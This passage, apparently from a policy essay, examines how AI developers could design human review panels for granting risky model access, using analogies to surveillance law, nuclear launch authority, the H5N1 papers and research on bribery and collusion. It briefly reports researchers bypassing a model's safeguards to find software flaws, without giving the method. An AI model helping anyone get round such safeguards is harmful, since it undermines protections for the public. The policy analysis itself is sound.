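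Finally, the developer has to decide which delays don't count toward the deadline. Clinton's order excludes time spent waiting for the applicant's answers and, on certain conditions, time spent checking the buyer abroad. This is fair to the reviewers, who can't control how quickly other people reply, but it also allows an agency to meet its deadline by asking questions. Under the current rules, if officials return a deficient application, the Bureau of Industry and Security restarts the count when the applicant submits a corrected version. The developer could exclude time spent waiting for others when it judges its reviewers, and publish the total wait from the day the requester first applied.

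### Who may grant emergency access

Some requesters can't wait even a few days. *Emergency access* is limited access granted before full review and reviewed afterwards. With a faster review, the requester still gets nothing until the reviewers finish.

The pathogen policy offers only a faster review, which must take no more than 30 days. The head of a department or agency, or their representative, can request it after consulting the president's science and national security advisers. The research must either be a necessary response to a declared health or agricultural emergency or be critical to national security, and its likely benefits must exceed its risks.

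A 30-day review could take up almost a third of the 100 days that the 2022 National Biodefense Strategy set as its goal for developing medical countermeasures. In 2023, the Institute for Progress proposed a broader exemption. During a declared public health emergency, scientists could work on countermeasures against the circulating pathogen or similar variants without the usual restrictions. The exemption would end with the emergency and would not cover work that made a pathogen more dangerous unless it directly served a countermeasure. These limits are sensible because they depend on things a requester can't easily invent, such as an official declaration and the identity of the circulating pathogen.

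An AI developer can close an account within minutes, faster than a government can act. If an urgent request is as likely as any other to be malicious, granting it without review would cause an expected 100 units of harm (a 2% chance of 5,000). Requiring approval from two on-call reviewers would reduce that to about three units, including the harm from the 2% of forgeries that deceive everyone. The full panel would reduce it by only about one more unit. Emergency access with two approvals is therefore worth the risk when waiting would do as much harm as wrongly refusing an ordinary request, and two people can often decide within hours.

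The two reviewers should come from different specialities, and neither should manage the requester's account. Staff should always confirm the requester's identity and employer first, since a phone call takes minutes and an impostor benefits most from skipping it. The requester should get only the help the emergency requires, on one named account, and someone should read the questions as they come in.

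For the virologist, that might mean 72 hours of access, limited to questions about one virus. The access would end automatically unless the full panel confirmed it within that time. Automatic refusal is a poor default for an ordinary request, but it suits an emergency one because the deadline puts pressure on the people who chose to skip the full review.

The developer should exclude some requests from emergency access, such as those to download a model's weights or get help making a pathogen more transmissible, because a time limit can't take back what the requester has learned.

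### The model of emergency surveillance

US surveillance law has used a similar arrangement for decades. In an emergency, the attorney general can authorise surveillance under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act before the special court approves it, if there isn't time to get an order and the facts would justify one. The procedure has several safeguards:

1. The attorney general must inform a judge when the surveillance begins.
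2. The government must apply to the court as soon as practicable, and within seven days at most.
3. Without an order, the surveillance must stop when the government has the information it wanted, when the judge refuses the application or when the seven days end, whichever comes first.
4. If the court never approves the surveillance, the government generally can't use what it learned in legal proceedings, or use or disclose information about Americans without their consent. The attorney general can make an exception for a threat of death or serious injury.

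The third and fourth rules matter most because they deter people from skipping the court without good reason. A developer can easily copy the third but not the fourth, since it can't stop a requester from using what she has learned. But if the panel later finds that there was no emergency, the developer could bar her from the emergency route and review her future requests more strictly.

When the panel later reviews emergency access, it should decide separately whether the requester deserved access and whether she needed it before the panel could meet. An honest scientist with a good project may have been able to wait. As in an appeal, the people who made the first decision shouldn't vote. The others should vote as if nobody had granted access yet, or they may approve the request just because it has caused no harm so far.

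### How emergencies become routine

An emergency route tends to attract cases that aren't emergencies. In 2007 the Justice Department's inspector general reported that the FBI had sent telephone companies more than 700 "exigent letters" asking for customers' records immediately. Many of the letters said that a subpoena would follow. Often there was no emergency, and nobody had requested the subpoena. The letters were quicker than the proper procedure, and the companies kept answering them.

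Lawmakers can also loosen the limits. In 1978 the government had 24 hours to apply to the court after emergency surveillance began. Congress extended this to 72 hours in 2001 and to seven days in 2008. There was a reasonable case for more time, since a long series of officials has to prepare and approve each application. But a longer limit also lets the government do more before a judge sees the case.

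A slow panel makes this worse. If an ordinary decision takes 11 weeks and an emergency one takes a day, both honest and malicious requesters have a strong reason to call their work urgent. If all 10 malicious requesters used the emergency route and the two reviewers' errors were independent, the developer would wrongly grant a request about once every 10 years, compared with once in 217 years under the full panel. Emergency cases would also go to the front of the queue and make everyone else wait longer, which would encourage more people to claim an emergency.

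The developer should publish the number of emergency grants each quarter and the share that the full panel later judged to be real emergencies. If that share falls, the on-call reviewers should be stricter. If the number of grants rises while the share stays high, the ordinary route is probably too slow, and the developer needs more review capacity. The developer could also require an executive to approve each grant beyond a quarterly limit. A hard cap would be dangerous because an epidemic could produce 20 urgent requests in a week.

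### Should one person be able to order a nuclear launch?

Nuclear launch is the extreme case, because both a wrong decision and a late one could be catastrophic. The two-person rule governs the crews who carry out an order, but a US president can give the order without anyone else's agreement.

The main argument for this arrangement is that there is little time to decide. A missile launched from Russia would take about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one launched from a nearby submarine might take half that. After officers had detected the attack, assessed it and briefed the president, the president might have less than 10 minutes to launch the land-based missiles before the attack destroyed them.

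Suppose a second official also had to agree, and the time to reach her and get an answer followed an exponential distribution with a mean of five minutes. She would fail to answer within 10 minutes about 14% of the time. Allowing any one of three officials to agree would reduce this to about 0.25%, provided that one attack couldn't kill or cut off all three. But the president would then need to persuade only the most compliant of them.

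Supporters of sole authority also argue that letting an official veto the president's order would weaken deterrence, because an enemy might doubt that the United States would respond. They add that a cabinet secretary with a veto would lack the president's mandate from voters. A determined president might also dismiss a secretary who refused and appoint someone more obedient, so the veto could offer less protection than it appears to.

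The argument against sole authority is that one person can be mistaken, drunk or mentally ill, and nobody has the formal power to stop the order. In 1974, during the last days of Richard Nixon's presidency, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told commanders to check with him before acting on an unusual order from Nixon. If so, he improvised a second approval that the law didn't provide for. False alarms are another danger. In November 1979, American warning screens showed a massive Soviet attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live system. Officers found the mistake within minutes, but a president under pressure to decide quickly might not have waited for them.

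Many reformers would therefore require a second approval only when the United States would be the first to use nuclear weapons. In 2018, Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman proposed requiring the defense secretary to certify that such an order was valid and the attorney general to certify that it was legal. A bill that Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu first introduced in 2016 would forbid a first strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorised the strike.

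The case for these proposals is strong, because a president considering a first strike usually has hours or days to consult someone. The case for a second approval is weaker once an attack is under way. Even then, American submarines at sea would probably survive and could retaliate later, so the president wouldn't have to decide within 10 minutes unless saving the land-based missiles was essential.

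Striking first is harder to distinguish from striking back in a crisis. A president who believed that an attack was about to begin might claim the exception for retaliation, and during a false alarm she would believe that one had already begun. A rule with this exception therefore needs someone other than the president to confirm that missiles are on their way.

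## Pressure from superiors, governments and customers

A second official can restrain a president only if she is willing to refuse the person who appointed her. Reviewers at an AI company are in a similar position, because an executive can appoint them, set their budget and decide whether they keep their jobs. A government or an important customer can in turn put pressure on the executive. All of this can happen without bribery or any other illegal act.

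Lawful pressure can do more damage than a bribe because it can reach every reviewer at once. Suppose an executive tells the 4-of-5 panel that she wants more approvals, and each reviewer then approves 30% of the requests they would have refused. Each reviewer now approves 37% of malicious requests instead of 10%, and the panel's chance of granting one rises from 0.046% to 6.6%. Bribing one reviewer to approve everything would raise that chance to only 0.37%. The pressure would also cut wrongful refusals from 40 a year to 21, so the executive might think she had improved the panel.

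### How pressure works without a bribe

The most direct method is to replace the reviewers. In June 2025 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members of the federal committee that advises on vaccines, and named eight replacements two days later. He said the old committee had too many conflicts of interest and had lost the public's trust. Critics said he wanted different advice. If an executive replaced only two of the five reviewers with people who approve everything, a request would need approval from just two of the other three, and the panel would grant about 60 times as many malicious requests.

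A budget cut can weaken a panel even if its members stay the same. If the developer halved the panel's hours but still sent it 500 cases, each reviewer would have an hour per case, less than the 75 minutes they need to read the file and write down their reasons.

Urgent deadlines and important customers often go together. On the evening before the space shuttle Challenger's launch in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, advised NASA in a conference call to wait for warmer weather. NASA officials objected strongly, and Thiokol's managers asked for a break, during which one of them told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The managers then recommended launching, without giving the other engineers a vote. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people on board. A presidential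 commission concluded that the managers had reversed their position to accommodate a major customer.

Someone who can't change who reviews a request can keep resubmitting it. Suppose a panel of five needs four votes to approve a request, and it refuses one sponsored by a sales manager with three votes in favour and two against. He resubmits it without new evidence, and each time, each of the two reviewers who voted against it has an independent 20% chance of giving way. One resubmission has a 36% chance of success, and the chance that at least one of three succeeds is 74%.

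A requester may also look for a friendlier panel. Two of the three ethics boards that received the investigators' invented medical device turned it down, but the third approved it, and a real company would have needed only that approval. In 2002 the US Food and Drug Administration considered requiring researchers to tell ethics boards about earlier reviews elsewhere. It dropped the idea in 2006 because it wasn't convinced that shopping for a board was a big enough problem, though boards can hardly report earlier refusals that nobody has told them about.

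Shopping for a panel is dangerous when some panels are more lenient than others. Suppose a developer has two panels as strict as the one in the example and a third that grants 3.1% of malicious requests. An impostor who can choose will go to the third. Assigning cases at random lowers her chance of success on a first attempt to about 1.1%, and sending any resubmission back to the same panel stops her from trying the others.

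Executives can also narrow the question they put to the panel. They might ask only whether the virologist's ten sample questions are safe to answer, then give her unrestricted assistance. All five reviewers could honestly say yes and still object to the access she receives. The reviewers should therefore vote on the exact access the developer will grant, and be free to raise objections beyond the question they were asked.

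### A biosecurity board reverses itself

A dispute over two bird flu papers in 2011 and 2012 showed that pressure can be hard to tell from persuasion. Teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had altered the H5N1 virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a model for human flu. H5N1 rarely infected people, but more than half of those known to have caught it had died. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* gives 340 deaths among 577 confirmed cases, and reports that one virologist disputed the death rate, objecting that nobody was counting people without symptoms.

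Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, reviewed both. *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* says the journals' editors requested the review, but *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* says US officials did. The board had no legal power over publication. It had up to 25 voting members, and 15 federal agencies and departments took part without a vote. The board was affiliated with NIH, which had funded both studies.

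In December 2011 the board voted unanimously against publishing either paper in full, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. It wanted the journals to omit the details needed to repeat the experiments, because it judged that the risk of misuse outweighed the benefits to science and public health. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* recounts the chair's explanation that the board didn't mean to keep those details from people with a legitimate need for them. Somebody would have had to decide who those people were, but no system for doing so existed. In January 2012 flu researchers agreed to pause such work for 60 days.

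The board met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised versions of the papers. It voted 18–0 for publishing Kawaoka's in full and 12–6 for publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's. Members had received a good deal of new information:

- Fouchier had clarified that the ferrets that caught his virus through the air did not die.
- Scientists argued that knowing the mutations would help them recognise dangerous strains in birds.
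- Intelligence officials had given a classified briefing on the risk of misuse.
- The government had just issued a policy for overseeing dual-use research.
- Officials had found no practical, lawful way to share the withheld details only with people who needed them. A World Health Organization meeting in February had also favoured full publication.

Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist and one of the six dissenters, complained to NIH about the meeting. He believed that officials had designed the agenda and chosen the speakers to produce the result, and that the board had heard too little from experts who disagreed. NIH disputed this.

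The votes are some evidence that new facts changed minds, because members treated the two papers differently and a third of them still opposed the one that worried them more. But Osterholm's complaint also has merit, because NIH had paid for the research and organised the meeting, and Fouchier supplied much of the reassurance about his own work. The loss of the middle option may have mattered most. In December members could recommend publishing the papers without the dangerous details, but by March their practical choice was between full publication and none, so a member could switch her vote without having become any less worried.

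Both explanations are probably partly right. If each member had written down in December what would change her mind, outsiders could have checked whether she heard it at the March meeting. Letting the likely dissenters choose some of the speakers would have taken almost no effort. The journals published both papers by the end of June 2012, but the retired judge Ehrlich (2014) still found no consensus in *H5N1* on how to oversee such research.

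### How US officials approved AI customers in June 2026

Much less is publicly known about how decisions were made in June 2026, when US officials influenced who could use the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI. No published account describes a panel, a vote or written criteria for choosing customers.

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It set up a voluntary scheme under which developers could give the government up to 30 days' access to their most capable models, and then work with it to select "trusted partners" for early access. Just Security points out that the order never defines a trusted partner. The order states that nothing in the section creating the scheme authorises mandatory licensing. The Commerce Department kept its existing powers over exports, and soon used them.

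On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Three days later the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using either. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It objected that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and argued that a narrow way round the safeguards didn't justify withdrawing a product from hundreds of millions of people.

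The government had acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software flaws, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same flaws. Alex Stamos, a security expert who reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research, also saw no risk beyond those other public models pose, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026). On 22 June OpenAI updated a security model that rivalled Mythos, and *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (Axios, 2026) noted that it met much less political resistance. Without published criteria, outsiders can't tell whether officials had a good reason to treat the two companies differently.

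On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed more than 100 US institutions to use Mythos 5. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) quotes his letter: "I have determined that appropriate safeguards are in place". The quote shows that Lutnick took responsibility for the decision, but not why each institution was on the list. Semafor also reports that officials had worried about a partner with links to China, which may have been one consideration. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5, the version with stronger safeguards, stayed blocked.

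**OpenAI.** The White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Lutnick also discussed the model with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved it. On 26 June OpenAI gave the flagship version, GPT-5.6 Sol, to roughly 20 customers. OpenAI said it shared names and the government gave feedback, according to Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026). It isn't clear who in the government had the final say.

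OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary, but officials made the request while a government order was keeping the models of OpenAI's main rival offline, so they had no need to threaten anyone. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, OpenAI said such a process shouldn't become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from the people who needed them, including those who defend computer systems.

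The Commerce Department lifted its controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but also flagged harmless requests more often. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models, along with staff and computing power for testing them. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, after further government tests.

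Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI a green light. A White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release models. If nobody officially made a decision, a refused customer has no one to appeal to. Representative Lori Trahan complained of "No law. No process. No oversight." A Commerce Department spokesman defended the government's handling of Anthropic by pointing out that it had taken only two weeks. Speed matters in an emergency, but the government could have published its criteria and named the decision-maker without taking longer.

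According to The Next Web, the administration had completed its framework by August but chose not to publish it. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner asked which models it covered in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (2026). The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency helps set the standard for the most capable models and also decides which models meet it. The paper proposes outside assessors and published criteria for trusted partners.

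### When requesters pay their reviewers

Customers influence reviewers most directly when they pay them. Commercial ethics boards, for example, review medical experiments for a fee, usually paid by the company that wants to run the experiment. The fee doesn't normally depend on the decision, but the company can take its next study to another board. So a fixed fee doesn't make reviewers independent if the requester also chooses them.

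Commercial boards reviewed 48% of studies of experimental drugs in the United States in 2021, up from 25% in 2012, according to a 2023 GAO report. There is little direct evidence on whether they are more lenient than university boards, partly because nobody has an agreed way to measure how well an ethics board protects people. GAO's earlier test of three commercial boards with the invented device doesn't settle the question, because it included no university boards. Defenders of commercial boards argue that a university's own board has a financial interest too, because the university wants the research grants.

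Experiments in other fields suggest that payment affects decisions. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In a two-year trial published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories polluted less. Because the researchers changed several things at once, the trial can't show how much of the improvement came from the change in payment.

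Another 2013 experiment, by Daniel Murrie and colleagues, looked more closely at loyalty to a client. They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the same offenders' files, and led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. Those who thought the prosecution had hired them tended to give higher risk scores. These were trained professionals using standard scoring methods, so reviewers of request files, who have more room for judgement, could easily show a similar bias.

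An AI developer can charge an application fee, but it should put the money in a common fund and choose the reviewers itself. The developer would still be paying reviewers whose approvals bring the developer income. Several developers could reduce this conflict of interest by jointly funding a pool of reviewers, as long as someone else chose them.

### Protecting reviewers from pressure

Fixed terms are a common protection, but Kennedy dismissed the vaccine advisers despite theirs. A term protects a reviewer only if nobody can end it early without showing misconduct or poor work. It should also be non-renewable, because a reviewer who hopes for a second term has a reason to please whoever grants it. With 15 reviewers on staggered three-year terms, an executive could replace only five a year, though the developer would have to train as many new ones.

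If outsiders appoint the replacements, the executive can't fill the pool with allies, even gradually, but the outsiders may answer to someone else. The Federation of American Scientists recommends federally funded research centres as assessors because they don't depend on AI companies for money. But these centres work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be better protected against pressure from companies than from the government.

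Secret ballots stop superiors from punishing individual votes, as long as the superiors can't guess who voted which way. If a panel has only one biologist, a refusal based on a point of virology is easy to trace to that person. Executives should therefore see only the result and any conditions, while the outside auditor reviews the reasons.

The developer can also have reviewers record every approach about a pending request from an executive, a salesperson, a customer or an official. US administrative law has a similar rule for formal hearings, where agencies must put improper private approaches about the merits of a case on the public record. Keeping such a log takes little effort and would discourage crude pressure. It would do little about pressure that nobody has to express, such as the pressure OpenAI faced while its rival's models were offline.

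A requester should be allowed to start afresh only when she has new evidence that staff can verify. Otherwise, the votes on her earlier request should still count. This is better than a strict cap on resubmissions, which would be unfair to honest requesters whose circumstances change. Under the rule for appeals, which requires seven approvals out of ten, the sales manager's request would need four approvals from five new reviewers, so wearing down one of the original reviewers would not help him.

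### When leaders overrule the reviewers

None of these protections matters if an executive can ignore the panel. Still, there is a good argument for letting accountable leaders overrule experts. A biologist can judge whether a project needs dangerous help, but has no special authority to decide how many vaccine projects society should delay to prevent one attack. Politicians who make that choice badly can be voted out, unlike members of an advisory board. Experts also have their own interests, and a leader may have seen intelligence that they haven't.

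The argument is strongest for general rules. Leaders can decide openly that wrongly granting a request is 5,000 times as bad as wrongly refusing one, and reviewers can apply that ratio to every request. The argument is weaker for individual cases, where a leader usually knows less about the request than the reviewers do and may want to help a particular customer. If only one of the five reviewers in the example approves a request, the odds are about 15 to 1 that it is malicious. If executives overturned five of the panel's 50 or so refusals a year at random, they would help four honest requesters and one malicious one. A leader with new information should normally give it to the reviewers and ask them to vote again.

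Leaders who overrule a panel should have to sign a specific reason. In December 2011 the US health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, overruled the Food and Drug Administration when it was ready to let girls of any age buy an emergency contraceptive without a prescription. She wrote that the manufacturer hadn't provided enough evidence about the youngest girls who could become pregnant. Sebelius had the authority to intervene, but her written explanation allowed a federal judge to examine her reason. In 2013 the judge called the decision politically motivated and scientifically unjustified, and ordered the agency to lift the restrictions.

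An AI developer could let one executive block a request that the panel approved, because a wrongful refusal does much less harm than a wrongful approval and the requester can appeal. Two executives, neither responsible for sales, should have to agree before the developer grants a request that the panel refused. In both cases the auditor should receive the signed reasons and compare them with those for similar requesters. Lutnick's letter would not meet this standard, because an institution left off his list couldn't tell from the letter how it differed from the ones he approved.

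## Bribery, collusion and deception of reviewers

Someone with no authority over a panel can still try to bribe, threaten or deceive its members. In one laboratory experiment, pairs of officials made corrupt deals almost twice as often as officials who decided alone. Pairs would be harder to bribe if neither official influenced the other. For example, if each would take a particular bribe 25% of the time, both would take it only about 6% of the time.

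### Are two people harder to bribe than one?

Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, had 192 people at a University of Munich laboratory play a bribery game for ten rounds. Each round had up to three stages:

1. A briber could send an official up to 12 units of money, which the experimenter tripled.
2. The official accepted or rejected the bribe. An official who rejected it kept only a third of the tripled amount, and the rest went to the public.
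3. An official who accepted could do the briber a favour, which gave the briber 16 units, cost the official 4 and cost the public 24. The official could also keep the bribe and do nothing.

The "public" was either four other participants or a donation to Doctors without Borders.

In some sessions two officials decided together, and either could veto a corrupt deal. They first chose separately, and if they disagreed, each learned the other's choice and chose again. If they still disagreed, they could exchange messages for a minute. If that didn't settle it, the honest choice took effect.

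Bribery succeeded in 25% of possible deals with one official, 42% with two officials who split the bribe, and 47% with two who each received the full amount.

The veto did little because the official who objected often gave in. When each official received the full bribe, the two initially disagreed on 32% of deals, and nearly three-quarters of those deals went through anyway. In more than half of the 132 statements that Schikora classified from their messages, officials argued for keeping the deals going or holding out for bigger bribes. They mentioned the harm to others in only about 12%. Pairs were also better than single officials at profiting from corruption. They rewarded large bribes more often, apparently to encourage the briber to keep paying.

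The experiment left out the risk of exposure, which is the main reason a second official should help. Neither official could report the other, and nobody could get caught. Participants earned at most €25 and had much less to lose than a reviewer who could go to prison. The instructions never mentioned bribery, and only 28 pairs of officials took part. The same people stayed together for all ten rounds, which gave them time to build trust.

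Later experiments had conflicting results. *Group Decision Making in a Corruption Experiment* (Frank, Li and colleagues, 2015) found groups more corrupt than individuals in both China and Germany, except among German women. *Do two bribe less than one?* (Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch, 2019) put the second person on the briber's side, so that two people had to agree to pay. This made no difference in a single round but reduced bribes when the game was repeated. The two bribers couldn't communicate, unlike the groups in the other experiments.

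Horten (2018), in *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle*, tested whether communication explains the disagreement. In this game a bribe succeeded only if two officials accepted it. Without communication, each official accepted half of the bribes and both officials accepted 25% of them, which is what independent decisions would produce. When the officials could chat for 30 seconds first, each accepted 52% and both accepted 41%. The chat hardly changed how often individuals accepted bribes, but it raised the correlation between their decisions from about zero to about 0.56.

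This was a student's seminar paper, and the participants played for snacks, so it is weak evidence on its own. But it fits Schikora's result and shows why a second reviewer may protect less against bribery than simple multiplication suggests.

Professional experience may not help much either. Bachler, Holzknecht and colleagues (2024), in *From Individual Choices to the 4-Eyes-Principle*, let finance professionals and students take money from 16 other people, either alone or in pairs who could chat. After adjusting for differences between participants, pairs took about as much as individuals. The game involved no bribes, so it tests selfishness rather than corruption.

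*Collaborative Dishonesty*, a meta-analysis of 87,771 decisions, found that people working together were less dishonest in field studies than in laboratories, and less dishonest when a third party would suffer. A reviewer who knows that wrongly approving a request could kill people may therefore resist collusion better than a laboratory participant playing for a few euros.

The experiments support requiring two approvals only if the approvers can't privately agree to be corrupt. Making them anonymous to each other isn't enough, because Schikora's officials were anonymous too and still colluded. Besides locking the first votes, the panel should hold its discussions where the outside auditor can read them. The drawback is that reviewers may then speak less freely, when discussion is supposed to bring out their doubts.

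### The price of a panel's votes

A larger panel isn't necessarily much more expensive to bribe. *Buying voters with uncertain instrumental preferences* (Louis-Sidois and Musolff, 2024) works out the cheapest way to guarantee winning a committee's vote. In its example, two of three members must approve a proposal that all of them dislike. Each member would suffer a loss between 0 and 1 if it passed, and only that member knows how large.

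If the buyer bribes only two of the three members, she must offer each of them 1, for a total of 2, because either could block the proposal. If she offers bribes to all three, the total falls to about 0.89, because each member expects that the other two will probably pass the proposal anyway and that refusing the money would achieve little. By the same formula, winning a 4-of-5 vote costs about 1.64 if she bribes all five members, compared with 4 if she bribes only four. Requiring unanimity costs her the most, because any member can then block the proposal.

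Dal Bó (2007) shows that a committee can be even cheaper to bribe. A buyer can promise a large sum to any member whose vote proves decisive and a trivial sum to the rest. If all five members of a panel that requires four votes accept the offer, no single vote is decisive, and the buyer pays almost nothing.

Bribing reviewers works only if the briber can find out how each one voted. The developer can keep individual votes secret from everyone but the auditor with almost no effort. A reviewer could then take the money and vote against the request anyway, and the briber couldn't tell who had cheated her.

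Hiding who is on the panel also helps. The table compares a fixed panel of five, whose members the briber knows, with a panel that the developer secretly draws from a pool of 15. It assumes that bribed reviewers always approve, that the others approve 10% of malicious requests, and that each person the briber approaches has a 20% chance of reporting her.

| Reviewers bribed | Chance of a grant, known panel | Chance of a grant, secret draw | Chance that somebody reports her |
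|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37% | 0.15% | 20% |
| 2 | 2.8% | 0.46% | 36% |
| 3 | 19% | 1.2% | 49% |
| 4 | 100% | 2.9% | 59% |

To be certain of four votes on a secretly drawn panel, someone would have to bribe 14 of the 15 reviewers, and there would be a 96% chance that at least one of them reported the bribery. A developer that already assigns reviewers at random can withhold their names with little extra effort, but it has to make sure the names don't leak.

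### When names leak or someone rigs the draw

In November 2025 a bug in OpenReview, a website that manages academic peer review, exposed the names of anonymous reviewers for the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading AI conference. OpenReview fixed the bug about an hour after the organisers heard of it. ICLR says the organisers learned within another hour that details of 10,000 submissions were already circulating. *ECHO* (2026) puts this at about 45% of the conference's submissions and says that reports of attempted bribery followed. ICLR also received reports of collusion attempts, threats and harassment that left reviewers feeling pressured to change their scores.

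A developer should be ready to draw new panels for every undecided request if such a leak occurs. In the earlier queueing model, a panel that can decide 12 requests a week has about four undecided at any time, so restarting them all would take at most 40 hours of work.

Reviewers can also reveal their own identities. *ECHO* suggests that the text of an anonymous review can help link it to the reviewer's own paper. A staff member should therefore write the message to the requester instead of copying a reviewer's words.

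Collusion is easiest when reviewers can choose their cases. In 2021 the computer scientist Michael Littman described groups of researchers who told one another which anonymous papers were theirs, asked to review each other's papers and gave them good scores. Assigning cases at random prevents this, though some cases will go to a reviewer who knows the subject less well than a volunteer would.

Random draws work only if nobody can tamper with them. At Madagascar's main port, software was supposed to assign import declarations to customs inspectors at random. In *Corruption in Customs*, Chalendard, Fernandes and colleagues (2021) looked for inspectors who handled the same broker's declarations far more often than chance would predict. They found that about 10% of declarations had been assigned in breach of the rules. These declarations carried a higher risk of tax evasion, yet inspectors cleared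 them faster and were less likely to call them fraudulent. Chalendard and colleagues observed no bribes, but they believe brokers were paying computer staff or the port manager to get the inspectors they wanted.

Customs then had an outside organisation make the draw, which almost eliminated the suspicious pairings. Within months, somebody in the computer department found a way to bypass it, and 7.2% of all declarations never reached the outside organisation. The same share of the panel's caseload would be 36 requests a year, enough to include all 10 malicious ones.

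Someone outside the company should run the random draw that assigns reviewers to requests, and the auditor should check that every request the developer received went into it. The auditor should also count how often each reviewer judges each institution's requests. If a university sends 12 requests a year, a random draw should give any one reviewer about four of them, with only about a 1 in 1,800 chance of ten or more. Both checks take little time once the records exist.

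Changing the reviewers regularly also makes corrupt relationships harder to build. *Staff Rotation* (Abbink, 1999) compared fixed pairs of bribers and officials with pairs that changed at random in each of 30 rounds. When the pairs changed, the average bribe was 44% lower, and decisions distorted by bribery fell by about two-thirds. *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle* (Fisar, Krčál and colleagues, 2020) found in an experiment that rotation didn't reduce the share of firms offering bribes, but officials accepted fewer of them.

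Abbink warns that rotation is expensive, because staff need more training and a wider range of skills. Rotation is also difficult for a panel, because the rule differs by type of request. The developer should assign new reviewers to the virologist's renewal, so that she can't build a relationship with the old ones, but should send a request resubmitted without new evidence back to the same panel.

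### A silent alarm for a coerced reviewer

If someone threatens a reviewer's family, she may not dare to refuse the request or call for help. The developer can give each reviewer a private signal, such as a phrase to include in her written reasons. When she uses it, the system records her vote as an ordinary approval but alerts a small security team, which gives the case to a substitute and gets help for her.

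If a reviewer who is being threatened raises the alarm, the person threatening her must not be able to tell. Secret votes help because, under a rule that requires four of five reviewers to approve, two other reviewers could have blocked the request. The response to her alarm also must not cause an unusual delay. If the developer always waited a day between approving an ordinary request and opening the account, the security team would have time to act without drawing attention. The wait would affect about 450 honest requesters a year and do about as much harm as 2.5 wrongful refusals.

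Reviewers will sometimes trigger the alarm by mistake, and the security team will spend a few hours on each false alarm. Reviewers also need to practise using it. Emergency requests can't wait a day, so the security team would have to be on call for those and ready to close an account at once.

### Impostors among the reviewers

A secret draw of reviewers doesn't help if the requester is in the pool under another name. *Identity Theft in AI Conference Peer Review* (2025) reports 94 reviewer profiles with fake identities. Typically, a dishonest researcher signed up to review using a real colleague's name, employer and publications, tried to get assigned to his own papers, and then praised them. Some created several such profiles to improve their chances of being assigned their own papers.

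All 94 profiles had a verified email address, meaning that someone had clicked a link OpenReview sent to that address. This proved that the person controlled the address, but not that they were the researcher named in the profile. Investigators exploited the same gap when they sent ethics boards a proposal from an invented doctor.

A video call is no longer good proof of identity either. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video meeting with AI-generated imitations of the firm's finance chief and other colleagues.

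The developer should check its reviewers at least as carefully as its requesters. It could call each reviewer's employer on a published number, meet the reviewer in person and give them a physical security key that they must use to vote. If this took eight hours per person, checking a pool of 15 would take 120 hours, plus travel. That is a modest amount of time, since an impostor can approve requests for years.

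### How three approvals failed at Bybit

Honest reviewers can still approve something they never intended to. On 21 February 2025, thieves took about $1.46 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange based in Dubai, in what was then the largest cryptocurrency theft on record. The money was in a wallet that released funds only after several people had signed. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) reports that the wallet required three signatures.

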